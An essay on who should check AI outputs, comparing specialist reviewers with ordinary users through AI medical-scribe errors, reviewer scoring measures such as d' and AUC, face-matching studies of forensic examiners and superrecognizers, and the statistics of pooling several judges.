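# Who Should Check AI Outputs: Specialist Reviewers or Ordinary Users

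## Who checks, what they check, and how checking is scored

AI systems make mistakes, and the organisations that use them depend on people to catch those mistakes. This is usually called human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. It includes both watching what the system produces and stepping in when something is wrong, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. A small number of trained reviewers can do the checking, such as doctors who approve AI-written notes. So can the much larger number of people who use the systems and sometimes notice that an answer is wrong. The two groups see different things, and medical records are a good example.

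In 2025 a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that his doctor's practice used an AI tool called Annie to summarise incoming documents for patients' files. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but Annie's summary described chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from angina, and added type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City. According to a health service representative, a medical summariser, a member of staff who checks such entries, noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The screening invitation followed. At a routine blood test, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through the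 file with the patient, which exposed the false entries.

The summariser was supposed to check each summary before filing it, and any careful reader should question a hospital in "Health City". The patient did not see the summary until much later, but he knew what had been wrong with him that day. Other errors are visible only to the reviewer or only to the patient. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England who read in an AI-written record that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage. The test result had read "null demyelination", but the AI scribe, a tool that listens to consultations and writes them up, had left out "null". A clinician with the result on screen could see the error at once, but most patients could not. In another case, a scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue their Prozac, which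 the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Anyone who had been in the room, including the patient, could catch that error.

### Reviewers, users and raters

A specialist reviewer is someone an organisation has selected or trained to judge one kind of output and assigned to do so. The medical summariser was one. An ordinary user is someone who uses an AI system for their own purposes and may notice or report its errors. A patient who reads an AI-written letter about their own health also counts as a user here, because they rely on the letter and know the case, even though they did not choose the software.

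User and reviewer are roles, and one person can hold both, as Gaube and colleagues point out. A doctor who turns on an AI scribe to save typing is its user, and becomes the assigned reviewer when the note needs a signature. The roles conflict, since the user wants to be finished and the reviewer is supposed to slow down. In other settings, different people hold the two roles. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient who talks to a mental health chatbot while oversight staff watch the conversation for signs of danger. The paper treats user reports as an important signal to overseers but does not count users as overseers.

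A third kind of person, the lay rater, appears mostly in research. Lay raters have no special training, and researchers or a company recruit them to judge outputs they did not ask for. Most experiments on how well "ordinary people" judge AI test lay raters. I would be cautious about assuming that the results also apply to users, because lay raters and users differ in motive and in what they know.

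Users want the answer and may lose something if it is wrong, but they usually aren't looking for errors, whereas lay raters have little at stake but are told to look for them. Lay raters could therefore be better than users at catching a plain factual slip, but they start at a disadvantage on anything that depends on the particular person. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that people said they had expressed in their own posts with the labels that outside annotators gave. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Emotions are an extreme example, since only the writer knows the answer, but a milder form of the problem appears when outsiders rate software. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found moderate reliability for accuracy and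 usefulness once they pooled the ratings, and much lower reliability for rapport. Many of the separate ratings also reflected a single general impression of quality.

Users judge a system by how well it suits their own work. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical people, about how they try out language models. Trying tasks from their own workflow was among the most common methods. Of the volunteers, 41% judged answers partly by how well they fitted that workflow, which a lay rater cannot do without a workflow of their own.

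### Knowing the subject and knowing the machine

"Specialist" can also mean two things. Ditz and colleagues distinguish domain experts, such as doctors and judges, from people trained to detect AI failures who may know little about the task. Subject knowledge matters. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students most often noticed false AI answers in coding and technical topics, which they knew, and people without expertise tended to miss subtle errors such as flawed reasoning. The same paper cites a result that medical trainees, even with some training, were only 55% accurate at detecting false AI statements overall and 44.2% accurate in complex clinical cases.

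Part of what reviewers lack may be knowledge of how these systems go wrong. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes and found that two wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where no examination can take place. A reviewer who knows about this error first checks whether the consultation was by telephone, but a good doctor who does not know about it may read an ordinary examination section and move on. Omissions are hard to catch for a similar reason. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, notes that the reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

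It is less clear whether people can learn this second skill quickly. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), participants learned descriptions of a language model's failure patterns and then predicted where it would fail. Their predictions improved notably in subjects such as sociology and elementary mathematics, but got worse in four others.

### Four points of review

People can check an AI system at four points, and the work differs at each.

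During training, raters score or compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers the raters prefer. A rater's mistake can therefore affect later answers too. If raters reward confident wrong answers, the model learns to give more of them.

Before release, testers run the system on cases they have prepared, often with known right answers. Buyers can run such tests too. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of AI scribes on two simulated consultations, and Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that scribes the province recommended regularly produced incorrect, incomplete and invented information. Such tests can expose common faults with little effort, but two conversations are unlikely to reveal rare ones.

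Once the system is in use, people check live outputs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out three arrangements: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving every decision can work well but takes a lot of time. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review, and a simulation in which clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft.

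Reviewers may also have to approve the actions of an agent, an AI system that does things such as sending a message or changing a file, before it takes them. Ordinary users do much of this when software asks them to click "allow". Delaying a harmless action also has a downside. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people work with AI, counts it as an error to refuse or cancel an action that breaks no written rule. It recommends raising the matter with whoever has the authority to decide.

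### How to score a reviewer

At all four points, the reviewer tries to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Reviewers are scored on their hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs they flag, and their false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs they flag. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong, and it depends on the AI system and the task, not the reviewer.

Take 10,000 outputs of which 100 are wrong, a base rate of 1%, and a reviewer with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate. The reviewer flags 90 of the 100 wrong outputs and misses 10. The reviewer also flags 5% of the 9,900 correct outputs, which is 495. That makes 585 flags, of which 90 are right, or 15%. In general, with base rate *b*, hit rate *H* and false alarm rate *F*, the share of flags that are right is

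*bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

This reviewer is good, but about five in six flags are groundless because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. Someone has to spend time on each flag. Plain accuracy would be a poor guide here, because the reviewer judges about 95% of the outputs correctly, while a person who approved everything unread would score 99%.

A reviewer's results depend heavily on the base rate of errors, which varies widely in practice. Medical Economics (2026) describes an evaluation in which 5.3% of 356 AI-drafted notes had significant errors. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. The table shows results for the same reviewer at each rate.

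| Source of the base rate | Base rate | Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Flags raised | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1% | 100 | 585 | 90 (15%) |
| Medical Economics | 5.3% | 530 | 951 | 477 (50%) |
| Fox and colleagues | 31.3% | 3,130 | 3,161 | 2,817 (89%) |

The figures from those two studies differ largely because the studies counted different things. Fox and colleagues measured how much the definition of a failure matters. They used AI models as reviewers, with clinicians checking samples of the verdicts, and found failures in between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes, depending on the standard applied. A base rate, and any hit rate that rests on it, therefore means little unless the reader knows what counted as a failure.

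Reviewers can also trade one kind of error for the other. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that a test that scores only hits rewards excessive flagging, since someone who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. It recommends mixing true but surprising statements with the errors and counting false alarms too. It then calculates sensitivity from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F* as *d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*), where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A reviewer who guesses gets 0, however many flags they raise. The reviewer in the worked example gets about 2.9.

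Another score, AUC, suits reviewers who give a degree of suspicion instead of a yes or no. AUC is the probability that a reviewer was more suspicious of a randomly chosen wrong output than of a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1.0 means perfect separation. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate or on how suspicious a reviewer must be before flagging an output.

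In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience rated how far they agreed with an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had secretly replaced some scores with ones at least two points off on a five-point scale. Comparing 26 planted errors with 80 sound scores, they found an AUC of 0.77. This means that if one planted error and one sound score were picked at random, the experts' agreement ratings would be lower for the planted error about 77% of the time, with ties counted as half.

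### The case for each group

The three main arguments for specialists are skill, accountability and time. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) gives a small example of the difference in skill. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged a response to be dismissive, at least one crowdworker read the same response as validating or understanding. The experts never split in that way. The size of the advantage in other fields needs to be measured.

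Reviewers are accountable for checking because they are assigned to do it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that European law appears to make the oversight staff of an organisation that deploys a high-risk system responsible for monitoring whether it is as accurate as its provider promised. Nobody can hold a patient responsible for failing to proofread a letter. Time is the least certain of the three, because an employer has to grant it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and superfluous details in AI-drafted replies can leave doctors with more editing to do. A doctor with a full clinic may sign the reply without making those edits.

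One argument for having users check AI outputs is that they far outnumber the reviewers any organisation could hire. In a March 2026 King's College London survey of 2,093 UK adults, seven in ten said they had used an AI chatbot. Users also see more of the outputs. If specialists read one output in a hundred, they leave the other ninety-nine unchecked, but nearly every chatbot answer goes to someone who asked for it and will probably read it. Users also know their own situation. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) collected several accounts from patients who had noticed errors that a health professional had missed, although one of those patients was also a healthcare professional.

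Older research on medical records suggests that such catches are common. For *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) sent a survey to 136,815 patients before AI scribes were in wide use, and 29,656 answered. One in five of those who had read a visit note reported a mistake, and 40% of them considered it serious. These figures may be skewed because patients with something to report may have been more likely to answer. *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* found that 26 of 210 patients reported errors. It notes that some such reports are disagreements with the doctor, which would make them false alarms. Its researchers could not tell how many errors the records contained, so they could not calculate a hit rate.

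## How much better trained specialists are than ordinary people

To measure the specialists' advantage, researchers need cases with known answers, a good number of working specialists, and ordinary people who judge the same cases. Few kinds of AI review have all three, but face matching does. The task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Police forces and passport offices do this every day, often to review a match that a face recognition system has proposed.

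### The 2018 face-matching study

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared 184 people in five groups. Phillips works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms.

Three of the groups were face specialists. Forensic facial examiners have extensive training and make slow, documented comparisons that can be used in court. Facial reviewers are also trained but work faster and less rigorously, for example to produce leads for detectives. Superrecognizers have no training. They qualified by scoring high on a face recognition test or because an employer, such as London's Metropolitan Police, already used them for their skill. The other two groups were fingerprint examiners, who are forensic professionals without expertise in faces,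 and undergraduates, who represented the general public.

Everyone judged the same 20 pairs of photographs, of which 12 showed one person and eight showed two different people. To find difficult pairs, the researchers started with 9,307 photographs of 507 people, sorted them by how hard they were for older algorithms, and kept pairs that even the better students had misjudged in earlier experiments. They then chose among those using examiners' results from a previous timed test. Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The students did the test in one sitting, but everyone else had three months and could use their own tools, because the researchers wanted to see examiners work as they do on real cases.

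The researchers scored everyone by AUC, which measures how often a person rated same-person pairs higher than different-person pairs. Comparing each of the 12 same-person pairs with each of the eight different-person pairs gives 96 comparisons. The median examiner got about 89 right and the median student about 65.

| Group | People | Median AUC | Share above the 95th-percentile student | Estimated hit rate at a 5% false alarm rate |
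|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% | 67% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% | 48% |
| Superrecognizers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% | 38% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% | 26% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | – | 16% |

The last column is converted from the median AUCs, assuming that ratings follow two normal curves of equal width, to give a better idea of what the gap would mean in practice. Suppose an AI had declared all 20 pairs to be matches, and the reviewer could reject no more than 5% of the true ones. The median examiner would catch about two thirds of the false matches, and the median student about one in six. Even the examiner would do much worse than the reviewer in the earlier worked example, who caught 90% at the same false alarm rate.

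All three specialist groups beat both control groups by margins that chance would rarely produce. The differences among the specialist groups were not statistically significant, but with only 13 superrecognizers, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Individual scores varied widely. Just over half of the examiners beat the 95th-percentile student, and at least one fingerprint examiner made no errors, but each specialist group also had at least one member who scored below the median student. Some of this spread is probably luck, because the test was short. Someone who badly misjudges a single different-person pair can lose 12 of the 96 comparisons, or 0.125 of AUC. Still, an employer who relies on job titles could end up with a reviewer who is no better than a student, so it makes sense to test people individually.

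The 57 examiners rarely made confident mistakes. They gave the top "same person" rating to 0.9% of the different-person pairs (about four ratings out of 456) and the top "different people" rating to 1.8% of the same-person pairs (about 12 out of 684). Students made such errors much more often. Caution probably explains part of the difference, since forensic professionals of every kind, including the fingerprint examiners, used the ends of the scale less than the superrecognizers and students did.

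### Pooled judgments and the algorithms of 2017

Phillips and colleagues also averaged the ratings of randomly chosen members of the same group, which tends to cancel out mistakes that the members do not share. The median AUC reached 1.0 with four facial examiners or three superrecognizers. It reached 0.98 with ten reviewers and 0.97 with ten fingerprint examiners, and seven fingerprint examiners were needed to match one facial examiner. Ten students reached only 0.88, clearly better than one student but still below the median for a single facial examiner.

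The researchers ran four face recognition algorithms on the same pairs. One from 2015 scored 0.68, the same as the median student, and the best of the 2017 algorithms scored 0.96, ahead of 73% of the face specialists. When they averaged one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores, the median was 1.0, higher than when they averaged two examiners' ratings. Averaging an examiner's ratings with the 2015 algorithm's scores did not improve accuracy.

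These algorithms are now outdated. By 2020, the most accurate systems failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches through 12 million good portrait photographs (NIST, 2020). *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern systems miss under 1% of matches, with a false match rate below one in a million, on the kind of images that governments use. Human help is therefore no longer certain to improve accuracy. In *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025), averaging in the judgments of people who were much less accurate than the algorithm usually made the result worse.

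People still review the matches, but the errors they need to catch have changed. Edakoth and colleagues collected false matches from four commercial algorithms and showed them to 801 untrained volunteers. Each volunteer saw three true matches and nine pairs of different people whom one of the algorithms had scored as especially similar, without seeing the algorithm's result. They caught about 91% of the false matches that occur at loose security settings, but only 79% of those that occur at strict ones. Strict settings produce fewer false matches, and those that remain are pairs of people who look very much alike.

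The untrained volunteers caught 79% of the false matches, but they also failed to accept a third of the true ones. If 100 of 10,000 matches were false, reviewers with those rates would flag 79 false matches and 3,267 true ones, so about one flag in 42 would be right. The real figure should be better, because the test used the hardest true matches available and its many different-person pairs may have made people suspicious. The researchers think trained examiners would catch more of the false matches, but they did not test any, so the experiment doesn't show how large the specialists' advantage is on the errors that current systems make.

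### Results from a working proficiency test

A test that researchers design to be hard may exaggerate or hide differences that matter in ordinary work. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) instead used the profession's own test, the 2018 edition of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' annual proficiency test, which checks practitioners on cases whose answers the organisers know. It had 20 pairs of faces that resembled high-quality casework. Sixteen examiners took it individually and 19 laboratories took it as teams. The researchers then gave it to 37 superrecognizers and 106 novices, most of them London police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces.

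| Group | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Laboratory teams | 97.4% |
| Facial examiners | 91.0% |
| Superrecognizers | 88.0% |
| Novices | 76.2% |

The examiners outscored novices by about 15 points, compared with a 25-point gap between the median examiner and the median student in the NIST study. The gap was smaller this time because the novices did better, while the examiners did about the same. Ten open-source algorithms averaged 87.6%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the examiners and superrecognizers.

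The laboratory teams had between two and seven members, 2.9 on average, and were more accurate than every group of individuals. Towler and colleagues did not know how the teams reached their answers, but they got similar accuracy by averaging the separate ratings of two or three experts. Much of the teams' lead may therefore come from combining more than one opinion.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. On a matching test that showed the body as well as the face, examiners in earlier research had scored 90% and students 82%. On a test modelled on passport work, where people search a list of candidates proposed by software, the figures were 69% and 46%. Even the specialists were wrong nearly a third of the time on the passport task.

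### How trained and gifted people differ

Examiners and superrecognizers had similar scores on the European test, but the examiners took much longer. They reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, or about 26 minutes a pair, while the superrecognizers reported 1.1 hours, or about three minutes a pair. Because they were faster, superrecognizers would seem to be the obvious choice for an employer who judged the work only by its accuracy.

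The superrecognizers made worse mistakes, however. Almost a third of their errors (31.8%) were confident judgments that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no such errors. When they were wrong, they had usually given a rating near the middle of the scale. They also answered "inconclusive" 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the superrecognizers, and did so more often on the pairs that superrecognizers tended to get wrong. The superrecognizers leaned towards "same person" overall, while the examiners leaned neither way. A confident false match can help to convict an innocent person. Towler and colleagues therefore suggest using examiners for evidence in court, and superrecognizers for quick work such as surveillance, where missing a face is a serious error and further checks can remove a false match.

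Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found a similar contrast when they reanalysed the ratings from the 2018 NIST study. The examiners' most common ratings were +2 and −2, and the superrecognizers' were +3 and −3. Examiners also agreed with one another more. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of examiners averaged 0.48 and pairs of superrecognizers 0.26. Agreement matters to an organisation because the outcome of a case should not depend on who is on duty. In both groups, people who were more confident overall tended to be more accurate, so a superrecognizer's confidence is informative, but a +3 from a superrecognizer does not mean the same thing as a +3 from an examiner.

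The direction of the superrecognizers' bias differed between the two datasets. On the European test, their confident errors were mostly false matches. In the NIST study, they made confident false matches about as often as the examiners did, and confident missed matches more often. They were highly confident in both datasets, but their lean towards "same person" may depend on the test or on who took it.

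Researchers disagree about who counts as a superrecognizer. In *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) criticise the NIST study for accepting people who had done well on any one of many tests, some of them not very sensitive. In *Design and Implementation of Forensic Facial Identification Experts Test*, a summary of the project behind that study, O’Toole (2020) describes superrecognizers as the top of the normal range of ability, not a separate kind of person. People often do well on one face task but unremarkably on a related one.

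Ramon and Vowels tested Berlin Police officers on material from real cases. Of the 270 volunteers who completed all the tests, 68 met a stricter laboratory definition of a superrecognizer, which requires good results in both face perception and face memory. As a group, these 68 outperformed their colleagues on all five police tasks, by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations. But the laboratory tests were not very good at identifying which individual officers would do best on the police tasks. A force that wants the best people for a particular job should probably test candidates on material from that job.

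### Whether specialists see more

Some specialists, such as superrecognizers, are better partly because they see things that other people cannot. Towler and colleagues gave seven superrecognizers a matching test with a limit of two seconds a pair, and they were clearly more accurate than students had been in earlier research. The sample was small and these people were exceptional even among superrecognizers, but the difference was large.

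Examiners, by contrast, did better than students on the same test in an earlier study, but only when they had 30 seconds. At two seconds, they did no better. NIST's *Study Reveals Forensic Facial Examiners Can Be Near Perfect*, which describes that study, reports that the examiners were also better than the other groups at matching upside-down faces. Turning a face upside down interferes with how people ordinarily recognise it as a whole, so this result suggests that examiners rely more on comparing separate features. That takes time, and their training seems to help little when they see faces only briefly.

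Specialists also know which features to compare. *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* describes earlier experiments in which examiners rated how similar 11 facial features were in each pair of photographs. Their ratings of the ears and of marks such as scars, moles and freckles best predicted whether the photographs showed the same person. Novices gave those features too little weight. Teaching novices to look at these features raised their accuracy by 6%, almost half of the examiners' advantage.

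A trained method can direct specialists' attention away from useful evidence as well as towards it. O'Toole reports an analysis of individual test items in which examiners used the inner part of the face better than untrained people did, but failed to use information in the outer part of the face and the body. This seems to conflict with the finding about ears, perhaps because the tests differed.

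It is roughly right that specialists see more than ordinary people when they have enough time and are examining something their method covers. Their advantage lies largely in where they look, how long they look and when they decline to answer. An organisation can change all three to some extent without hiring anyone new.

### Training, talent, time and tools

None of these comparisons randomly assigned people to become examiners. The examiners in the NIST study had training, years of practice, professional software, a reputation to protect and three months to complete the test. They may also have chosen the work because they were good with faces. The students had one sitting, no tools and little reason to care about the result. The 25-point gap between the two groups' medians reflects all of these differences.

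The fingerprint examiners had the same three months as the facial examiners, could use image software, and were used to careful forensic comparison, but they had no training in faces. They scored 0.76, which is 0.08 above the students and 0.17 below the facial examiners. So roughly a third of the gap between students and facial examiners could come from time, tools, motivation and general forensic skill, and two thirds from something specific to faces. The estimate is rough because, even with the same deadline, the facial examiners may well have spent longer on each pair and had better tools for comparing faces.

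Another check is to test specialists without their extra time and tools. In *Jack of all trades, master of one*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2024) gave examiners and novices the same online tests, with 160 comparisons and some other tasks in about an hour, or less than half a minute per comparison. Facial examiners still beat novices at matching faces, with an average sensitivity (*d′*) of 2.19 against 1.65, so long hours in the laboratory don't fully explain their advantage.

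That leaves training and talent. If training were the main cause, training courses should make people better at comparing faces, but those tested mostly don't. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested trainees before and after four courses that government agencies use. Two one-hour online courses produced no measurable improvement in students. A half-day course produced none in 204 staff of an Australian agency, who had been comparing faces for seven years on average, though 93% of them believed afterwards that they had improved.

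A three-day course for British police staff did somewhat better. It introduced the feature-by-feature method that examiners use, and the trainees improved on a standard test with good photographs. They did not improve on the test that resembled their own casework. After the course they got 72% of it right, compared with 71% for a control group of students.

Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough either. In earlier research that Towler and colleagues cite, passport officers searching lists of candidates were wrong on more than half their decisions, the same rate as novices, and those with more years in the job were no more accurate. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports a similar failure among security professionals looking for rare fake IDs. Both groups are specialist reviewers, but the strong results come from forensic examiners, a much more select group.

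Unlike most passport officers, examiners receive long mentoring from senior colleagues, with feedback on their decisions. This mentoring may explain examiners' advantage, but no study here followed trainees through it. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (2026) attributes examiners' skill to rigorous training and professional experience "rather than innate ability alone". Hahn and colleagues are more cautious, saying their data could not settle the role of training. Mentoring might produce the examiners' habits, or the profession might keep people who already had them. Research on fingerprint trainees, which Growns and colleagues cite, suggests that selection matters at least somewhat, because trainees' skill before training predicted how well they performed later.

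Examiners' caution looks more like a product of training than the rest of their behaviour does. Superrecognizers who worked for the police were more inclined to answer "same person" than those from the general public, so police work does not by itself make people careful about false matches.

One experiment with AI outputs separates talent from training. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people one face at a time and asked whether it was real. Without training, superrecognizers identified 41% of the artificial faces, and two control groups identified 30% and 31%. Other participants first had about five minutes of instruction. They saw examples of telltale faults, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or a strange join between hair and skin, and practised on a few faces with feedback.

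The instruction helped superrecognizers and ordinary participants by about the same amount. The researchers had reasoned that superrecognizers would gain less if they were already spotting the faults it described, so their initial advantage probably came from other cues. Talent and training both helped here, and an organisation could combine them.

The five-minute lesson helped, perhaps because it covered the faults that one kind of image generator leaves behind. The half-day course, which did not help the Australian staff, tried to improve a general skill that they already practised daily. It may be quicker to teach people how a machine fails than to improve their judgment, at least where the failures follow a pattern. That knowledge will probably go out of date sooner, though, because a newer generator may not make the same mistakes.

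### How narrow the skill is

The fingerprint examiners scored 0.76 on faces, which shows that some forensic skill carries over to a neighbouring field, but not enough to match its specialists. Growns and colleagues tested this systematically with 13 face, 42 fingerprint and 30 firearms examiners, plus 93 novices. Everyone compared faces, fingerprints, cartridge cases and prints from made-up stamping tools that nobody had seen before. The figures below are average *d′*, where 0 means guessing.

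| Task | Specialists in that field | Examiners from other fields | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.19 | 1.91 | 1.65 |
| Fingerprints | 2.91 | 1.60 | 0.38 |
| Cartridge cases | 3.39 | 3.16 | 2.31 |
| Made-up prints | – | 2.29 | 1.41 |

On every task that had its own specialists, those specialists did best, examiners from other fields came second and novices came last. The examiners also beat novices on the made-up prints, which were new to everyone. The smaller differences are uncertain because the researchers recruited far fewer than the 50 examiners they had hoped for in each field, but the order was the same each time.

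How well examiners did in their own field barely predicted how well they did in the others, with a correlation of −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. An organisation could not safely assume that its best fingerprint examiner would be unusually good at judging faces. Examiners' general advantage over novices also had limits, as they were no better at learning how often certain features appeared in a series of patterns. They seem to share a skill at comparing two things side by side, and *Match me if you can* found that untrained people also have this skill to varying degrees.

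The novices did much better on some tasks than on others. On faces they were not far behind the specialists, presumably because everyone has a lifetime of practice. On fingerprints, which hardly anyone looks at closely, they were barely better than guessing. The specialists' lead was 0.54 on faces, 1.08 on cartridge cases and 2.53 on fingerprints. If this pattern holds more widely, the NIST study may understate how much specialists add in fields where people get no everyday practice.

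### From faces to text, code and agent actions

No study described here compares working specialists with ordinary people on AI-written text, code or the actions of AI agents as carefully as the face-matching studies do. Any estimate for those tasks based on face-matching figures would be a guess, but some of the reasons behind the face-matching results should apply more widely.

The gap should depend on how much relevant practice ordinary people have. They get constant practice with faces but almost none with fingerprints, and code is probably more like fingerprints. Someone who has never programmed has almost no basis for judging it, whereas most people have some idea whether a letter is rude or a summary leaves out the main point. Even in everyday matters like tone, though, experts were more consistent than crowdworkers in the empathy study in the previous section.

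Skill at checking AI outputs should also be narrow, perhaps more so than examiners' skill. Examiners from different fields could use the same basic method, comparing two images feature by feature. A doctor who checks a clinical summary and an engineer who checks a database query have much less in common. "Trained reviewer" is therefore too broad a qualification. Someone who reviews an agent's changes to a payment system needs to know payment systems, and a strong record of reviewing other kinds of code may be weak evidence that they will do it well.

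Face matching also favours specialists in a way that most AI review doesn't, because both photographs are in front of the reviewer and nothing an ordinary user knows about their own life would help. In AI review, a false statement in a summary may look ordinary until someone opens the source document. With agents, the right answer can depend on what the user wanted. A security specialist can tell that a command will delete a folder, but may not know whether the user still needs the files in it. Training doesn't supply that knowledge, so the specialist would have to ask.

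Facial examiners needed more than two seconds a pair to do better than students, and on the European test they took almost half an hour. If an AI agent asks for approval every few seconds and the work stops until someone answers, a specialist may not have time to use the method that makes them better. Examiners also answered "inconclusive" in 9.1% of their comparisons, which helped them avoid confident mistakes. If the only buttons are "allow" and "deny", a reviewer who is unsure has to guess because they can't send the action on for a longer look.

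## When adding more judges improves a decision

An organisation that can't afford specialists might try to compensate by pooling the judgments of several non-specialists, which partly worked with ten students in the 2018 face-matching study. How much pooling helps depends on how accurate each person is and how often they all make the same mistake.

### What averaging cancels

Suppose several people rate how suspicious an output looks. Part of each rating reflects what separates wrong outputs from correct ones. The rest is noise, such as a lapse of attention or a detail that misled one rater. When noise raises one person's rating and lowers another's, averaging partly cancels it out. The useful part remains because it moves everyone's rating in the same direction.

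Averaging doesn't remove noise that people share, either. If two strangers have the same unusual nose, most raters will lean towards "same person", and the average of a thousand ratings will be about as far off as the average of ten. Error correlation is the degree to which two judges make mistakes on the same cases. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two always err together.

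A simple model shows how much this matters. The sensitivity score *d′*, which the first section calculated from a hit rate and a false alarm rate, can also be defined from ratings. It is the gap between the average rating of wrong outputs and the average rating of correct ones, in units of noise (the standard deviation of ratings within each class). Take *n* judges who are equally good and equally noisy, and let every pair of them have error correlation *r*. Averaging their ratings leaves the gap as it was. It multiplies the variance of the noise by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, so the noise itself shrinks by the square root of that. The pooled score is therefore

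*d′* of the group = *d′* of one judge × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)).

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated, *d′* grows with the square root of *n*, so four judges are twice as sensitive as one. If the correlation is 1, extra judges add nothing. For correlations between 0 and 1, the fraction under the root approaches 1/*r* as the group grows, which limits how sensitive the group can become. That fraction is the effective number of judges, meaning the number of fully independent judges who would be as sensitive as the group.

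One more step turns *d′* into AUC. Pick a wrong output and a correct one at random. Their ratings differ by *d′* on average, and since both ratings are noisy, the noise in the difference is √2 units. The chance that the wrong output gets the more suspicious rating is then

AUC = Φ(*d′*/√2),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a distance on the normal curve back into a proportion.

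### From one student to a crowd

In the 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, the two classes were same-person and different-person pairs. The median student had an AUC of 0.68, which implies a *d′* of 0.66. Ten such students with no shared errors would together have a *d′* of 2.09, or an AUC of 0.93, the same as the median examiner's. The actual median AUC for ten pooled students was 0.88. The formula gives that figure if *r* is about 0.065, which makes the ten students equivalent to about six independent ones.

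The table extends the calculation to other group sizes. Its last column shows a higher correlation for comparison.

| Students pooled | AUC if *r* = 0 | AUC if *r* = 0.065 | AUC if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

A correlation of 0.065 has a negligible effect with three judges, but it determines how well a crowd can do. On this model, it would take about 27 students to match one median examiner, and even an enormous crowd would level off near 0.97. At a correlation of 0.3, the first ten people provide almost all the benefit of a crowd.

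These figures are only illustrative. The researchers pooled no more than ten people, so every row beyond ten is extrapolation. The students also differed in ability, so weak members could account for part of the shortfall that the model treats as shared error. Pools of seven and ten fingerprint examiners reached 0.94 and 0.97, which imply correlations of about 0.07 and 0.05, close to the students' figure. Superrecognizers do not fit the model at all. Pairs of them had a median of 0.98, but two equal and fully independent judges who each score 0.83 should reach only 0.91. These medians are rough, though, because there were few superrecognizers and the test was short.

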